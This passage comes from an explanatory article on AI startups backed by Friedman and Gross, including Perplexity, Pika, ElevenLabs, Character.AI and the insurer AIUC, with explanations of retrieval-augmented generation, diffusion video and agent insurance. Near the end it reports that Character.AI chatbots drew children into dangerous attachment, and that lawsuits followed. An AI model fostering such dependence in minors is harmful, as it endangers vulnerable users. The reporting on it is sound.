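Sutskever became chief executive after Gross left. He told Patel that Gross had in a sense said yes to Meta's failed bid for SSI. Gross may have lost confidence in SSI's plan, or he may have preferred Meta's offer. Sutskever had become less strict about the plan by then, and said SSI might release something before superintelligence, partly so that people could see what powerful AI is like.

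SSI has published very little about its research. Its $32 billion valuation reflects investors' faith in Sutskever more than any known result.

### Chips and data

MatX, founded by two former Google engineers, is a narrower bet than the Andromeda cluster. Andromeda's GPUs can run many kinds of AI, including Keen's. MatX designs its chips around large language models, so it needs demand for compute to grow and language models to remain a major use of it. If a small agent on a desktop computer turned out to be the way to AGI, MatX might not benefit. Other investors backed the company in a 2026 funding round, but that doesn't show how well its chips perform.

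Gross did not think every task needed a data centre. In *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI* (Thompson, 2024), he compared a person, who uses perhaps 100 watts at rest, with a MacBook, which uses about 80, and saw no reason why a model on a laptop couldn't handle most simple work. He admitted that this was hard to reconcile with the rush to build data centres, but suggested that the cloud might do harder work, such as discovering new drugs and sources of energy.

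In the same interview, Friedman described three camps in the debate over what limits AI progress. The "scaling purists" want more compute, a second camp thinks the field needs better algorithms and therefore more researchers, and a third thinks the field is running out of good data. He did not side with any of them, and said the bigger problem for users was a lack of good products.

His own experience suggested that data was the problem. He had built a bot that used a language model to browse the web, and switching to GPT-4 barely improved it, which he blamed on a lack of browsing data in the model's training. By April 2026 he was more definite, saying in the Stripe conversation that models "are what they eat" and that when a model can't do something, the reason is usually data. Coding agents work well because developers have built good training tasks for code, and he expected agents in other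 fields to improve as people built such tasks for them.

Javed starts from nearly the same observation but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that if human experts must prepare the training data for every new skill, they will always be the bottleneck, because the world contains endless things to learn. Friedman thinks each field will get easier as models acquire related skills, and that models may help to build the data. They disagree mainly about how much of that work AI can take over. Friedman's position fits Magic and the big labs much better than it fits Keen, which he nonetheless helped to fund.

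### "AGI Trades" and the slow part

Gross published "AGI Trades", a list of questions for investors, on his website on 14 January 2024. The list gives no date for AGI. According to StationLM's transcript of a 2026 podcast about the list, Gross first asks readers to suppose that progress continues and that GPT-5 can accept a task, work on it for a while and return results. In this scenario, the agent could do a modest fraction of the jobs on Upwork, the freelance marketplace that AI Grant had asked about in 2022. Gross then asks what people should do if everyone can hire a thousand such agents.

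That premise is much weaker than AGI, and the podcast's hosts thought GPT-5.4 met it in March 2026. Gross asked about its consequences: where the profits would go, whether copper was too cheap, whether San Francisco would become the new Detroit, and what would happen to India. He estimated that $250 billion of India's exports were in effect work GPT-4 could do.

TBPN Digest's *Daniel Gross's 2024 AGI predictions scored two years later* (2026) found that chips, power and copper were the best trades. Nvidia's market value rose by about $3.2 trillion, and copper went from $3.75 a pound to a peak of $6.61. San Francisco's office vacancy rate fell. Large Indian IT firms cut 58,000 jobs in 2024 and 2025, though some had probably overhired during the pandemic.

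Calling these results "predictions scored" gives Gross too much credit, because he asked a question about copper rather than forecasting that its price would rise. The winning trades also depended on how much companies spent on AI, which could rise sharply whether AGI was two or twenty years away.

Friedman came closer to giving a timeline in April 2026. Patrick Collison had joked that it was day 120 of the singularity, the point when AI progress becomes too fast for anyone to predict what follows. Friedman replied that it did feel that way and that "this is the slow part". He said researchers still have to discuss experiments, attend meetings and sleep, but every lab is trying to automate their work, and progress will speed up as the labs succeed.

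He added that even the most pessimistic people in the field expected the singularity to take 15 or 20 years. He was describing other people's estimates and did not use the term AGI. He also understated the range of opinion. In a large survey of AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, so many of them expected it to take longer than 20 years. The survey predates most of the recent progress.

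Gross was more cautious on the same stage. He did not know whether the singularity would push prices up or down, and said anyone with total conviction about what comes next "ought to get themselves checked". He said the best startups to found in 2036 would differ from those of 2026, but he expected startups to remain worth funding.

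## How did Perplexity, Pika and the other product companies fare?

Perplexity and the voice company ElevenLabs became large businesses, Pika grew much more slowly, and Character.AI went bankrupt. The partners backed all four when they thought AI models could do far more than existing products allowed.

In June 2024 Friedman told Thompson that there was still a "massive capability overhang" and that he was shocked by how little had happened. He was drawing partly on his experience with GitHub Copilot, where much of the work had gone into the interface. The team had to find out how long a programmer would wait for a suggestion and how to make the inevitable errors tolerable, and a better model would not have settled either question.

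If products are the bottleneck, a startup may not need its own model. Friedman expected the price of using models to keep falling by 90% a year, so a task that cost $1 would cost 1 cent two years later. He also thought no lab would have pricing power with several at about the same level. Steinberger had justified training Magic's own models by warning that a supplier could double its price.

Gross was more worried about habit. He said a consumer product had to be "so great that people actually leave the defaults", and he thought founders always underestimated how good that had to be. The image generator Midjourney had managed this despite its plain interface because its pictures were so impressive. Unless a competitor made a similar leap in quality, Google might keep its users even with weaker AI.

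### How an answer engine works

Perplexity calls its product an answer engine. An ordinary search engine returns a list of links, while Perplexity returns a short written answer with citations, as the company explained in AIwire's *Perplexity AI Launches iOS Version of Conversational Answer Engine* (2023). A typical system of this kind works in three steps:

1. It turns the question into one or more searches and fetches current pages.
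2. It splits the pages into passages and ranks them by relevance. One common method converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the lists. A passage about the cost of borrowing can therefore match a question about interest rates.
3. It puts the best passages into a language model's context window, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them and cite them.

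This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model doesn't need to have learned yesterday's news in training, because the search supplies it. But the search can miss the right page. The model can also cite a page that doesn't support its claim, so a citation helps only if the reader checks it.

Perplexity could start with other companies' models because it needed them mostly to read and summarise. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told Fortune (2024), "We don't train the foundation models," and compared the company to someone who plays an orchestra. Perplexity could also switch to a better or cheaper model without rebuilding the search system.

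### Which partner backed Perplexity, and when

Friedman invested in Perplexity's seed round and again in its $25.6 million round in March 2023, according to Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that advised the company. In January 2024 Perplexity raised $73.6 million at a valuation of $520 million. Toolradar, a company directory, lists Friedman as an investor in that round too, but such directories can contain errors.

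Gross led the next round, $62.7 million in April 2024, and Friedman took part as an existing investor, according to Latham & Watkins (2024). SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI lands $63M funding for generative AI search at $1B valuation* (2024) noted that the valuation had doubled since January to more than $1 billion. Gross paid about twice the January price, which is much better evidence that he believed in the company than AI Grant's standard $250,000. It is not public how much of the round he supplied or whether the money was his own or NFDG's. NeuronFeed's *Nat Friedman & Daniel Gross*, another directory, lists NFDG as an investor in a $250 million round that June.

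At Perplexity's later valuation of $20 billion, shares from April 2024 would be worth nearly 20 times their cost, before dilution.

### From answers to agents

The table shows Perplexity's annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Date | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $7 million |
| End of 2024 | $63 million |
| June 2025 | $148 million |
| End of 2025 | $232 million |
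| April 2026 | $500 million |
| August 2026 | over $750 million |
| November 2026 | $1 billion |

Most of these figures are estimates from the research firm Sacra, including those in its *Perplexity*. The August figure comes from 虎嗅网's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026), a Chinese article. The last figure has the best support because Srinivas said in November that annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026).

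Perplexity's revenue more than quadrupled in 2026, but search with citations was probably not the main reason. Asplund's *Perplexity at $148M/year* points out that every model lab offered something similar by mid-2025. By then Perplexity was betting on Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can carry out tasks. In February 2026 it launched Computer, an agent that divides a job among several companies' models. Asplund's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* describes this as a retreat from advertising and the mass consumer market towards professionals who will pay.

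Better models from the big labs made Perplexity's first product ordinary, but they also made its second, Computer, possible. Computer competes directly with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also supply Perplexity with models. Perplexity argues that a long job may need one model for research and another for code, and that a lab has good reason to use only its own. That advantage shrinks if one lab is best at nearly everything. OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor suggests that Perplexity could lose access to models too, although OpenAI said it acted because it distrusted Cursor's new owner.

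Perplexity only partly passes Gross's test. More than 100 million people use it each month, so many people have at least tried an alternative to Google. But its fastest growth came from selling agents for work, and Gross had said that selling to businesses followed somewhat different rules. Perplexity's browser, Comet, is another way around the problem because the company can set the default there itself.

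In August, Nvidia was discussing an investment that would value Perplexity at more than $30 billion. It had first considered paying billions to license some of Perplexity's technology and hire some of its staff, according to 虎嗅网. The valuation would have been about 40 times annualised revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 20.5 for Anthropic. Sacra still lists Perplexity's valuation as $20 billion. In June, *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was planning to go public in 2028. By November, Srinivas thought 2027 was possible, according to *Srinivas* (Dobler, 2026).

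### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity began in November 2025 over Comet's ability to shop on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a court order that kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August.

The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Comet runs on the shopper's own machine. When someone asks it to find an item, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the shopper accesses the site, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win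 under the federal hacking law or its Californian counterpart.

This leaves Amazon free to set terms of service for its customers. The result may also differ for an agent whose browser runs on the developer's servers, since those servers would contact Amazon directly. In September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court.

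Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity in 2024, accusing it of copying its articles, and The New York Times did the same in 2025. CNN has also sued over its stories, videos and images. Perplexity has asked the judge to narrow CNN's case, arguing that it isn't liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

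That resembles the argument that worked against Amazon, because it moves responsibility towards the user, but it is weaker here. Shoppers choose to visit Amazon, while people who ask Perplexity about the news don't choose which articles it copies. The publishers' cases also threaten more of the business, because an answer engine needs publishers' pages to produce answers that people can read instead of those pages.

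### Pika and the video race

Demi Guo left a Stanford doctorate to found Pika in April 2023 with Chenlin Meng, a fellow student. They had tried making long films with AI and decided to build an easier tool, according to Fortune (2025). Friedman and Gross led the first two funding rounds. By November 2023, Pika had raised $55 million and more than half a million people had used its product. The venture firm Lightspeed led a $35 million round, so the first two rounds totalled about $20 million.

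A video generator usually starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a clip. During training, developers mix real clips with noise:

noisy clip = (1 − t) × clip + t × noise

The value of t runs from 0, for a clean clip, to 1, for pure noise. In one common method, the network learns to predict the noise minus the clip. To make a new video, it starts at t = 1 and subtracts a fraction of the predicted difference at each step. If one number in the clip starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.8, the difference is −1.2, and subtracting a sixth of it at each of six steps adds 0.2 each time.

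The first predictions are blurry because many different videos would fit the prompt, and the network revises them at every step. The prompt, converted into numbers, guides each prediction. The network works on many frames together, which helps keep a character's face consistent.

Pika's H3 Flex, released in October 2026, needs only six steps to generate a video. Each step requires another pass through the network, so fewer steps make generation faster. The model produces video with sound and accepts up to 12 reference inputs to guide a shot, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone can download it, but Pika offers higher resolutions through its paid service.

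Pika has changed direction several times. It began in 2023 as a bot on the chat platform Discord, added a website for making and editing clips that November, and by October 2025 had a social app that resembled TikTok. OpenAI had released its own social video app, Sora, weeks earlier. The Rundown AI's *Pika previews Enact for directing AI video in real time* (2026) described Pika's November 2026 preview of Enact, which is meant to let a user move actors and control the camera while a scene plays. Enact is still a preview, but it fits Friedman's view of products well because its main novelty is a new way to control a model.

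Pika's last known valuation is $470 million, from an $80 million round in June 2024, according to Sacra's *Pika*. Investors were still interested in video after that. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* describes a revival in the autumn of 2026, when Utopai, another video startup, passed a $1 billion valuation. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reports that Katzenberg, a film producer, and the former head of OpenAI's Sora app were also planning a company to train video models for filmmakers. Pika's problem is more likely to be competition than a lack of demand.

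### Voices, songs and characters

ElevenLabs trains its own voice models but benefits from other companies' language models. In a customer-service call, one model turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes the reply, and a voice model speaks it. ElevenLabs lets its customers choose the language model, so when OpenAI or Google improves one, callers get better answers and the voice becomes more useful. ElevenLabs' valuation rose from about $100 million in June 2023, when the partners co-led its round, to $11 billion in February 2026. The big labs also sell single models that take in speech and reply in speech, and these are a threat to ElevenLabs.

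Suno, which generates songs, also built its own models, and investors valued it at $2.45 billion in November 2025. The record companies Universal, Sony and Warner sued it in 2024 over the recordings it used for training, and Warner settled the following year in exchange for a licensing deal.

These companies suggest that startups tend to do better when they can build on other companies' models than when they have to compete with them. Perplexity and ElevenLabs can use better language models to improve the products they sell, whereas Pika has to compete with better video models from Google. Suno is an exception, which shows that a startup that builds its own model can still do well, at least for a time.

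Character.AI doesn't fit the rule well. Two former Google researchers founded it to let people talk to chatbots that play characters, and in March 2023 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology. Much of that money bought out shareholders, so early investors may have made a profit. The amount Friedman or NFDG received is not public. Character.AI then began to rely more on outside models, which should have made its product cheaper to improve.

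Two months later, a Florida mother sued after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbots. Other families also sued, and in late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, about 3% of the 2023 valuation. The sale still needs a court's approval and excludes the accounts and data of under-18s.

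The lawsuits may not fully explain the failure, because Character.AI had also lost its founders. But better models seem an unlikely cause, because people did leave the products they used by default for Character.AI. Some of those people were children who became dangerously attached to it.

### Insurance for AI agents

In July 2025, NFDG led a $15 million round for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which combines a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. AIUC benefits when the labs release more capable agents, because businesses then give those agents more work that could go wrong.

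The standard, AIUC-1, lists what a company should do to make its agent safe and reliable, such as protecting customers' data and testing for harmful output. An auditor checks whether the company does these things and whether the agent withstands attempts to make it misbehave. The insurer uses the results to decide whether to offer a policy covering certain losses caused by the agent, and at what price.

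If an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, the insurer expects to pay $20,000 a year on average and must charge more than that to cover its own costs. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1%, the expected payment falls by $10,000. The insurer can pass that saving on as a discount, which gives the company a reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the discount. Insurers also see claims from many customers, so they can learn which safeguards work and update the standard.

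The incentive depends on the quality of the audit. A company can change its agent's model after passing, and the new model may fail in new ways. AIUC also has a commercial interest in certifying customers, since it wants to sell them policies. Lax audits would cost AIUC money if it had to pay the resulting claims, but it has less reason to be strict if another insurer bears most of the losses.

Losses are harder to insure when customers share a model. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 2% chance a year of losing $1 million, the insurer should expect about 20 claims a year, totaling $20 million. But if they all use the same model, one flaw could produce 1,000 claims at once, totaling $1 billion. An insurer can limit how many customers rely on one model or exclude such events, but an exclusion would leave customers unprotected when they most need cover.

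Policies also have limits. If a policy pays at most $1 million and an agent causes $100 million of damage, the insurer's price reflects only the first 1% of the harm. Insurance can therefore do a lot to prevent wrong refunds and leaked data, but it gives much less incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would exceed the policy limit or bankrupt the insurer.
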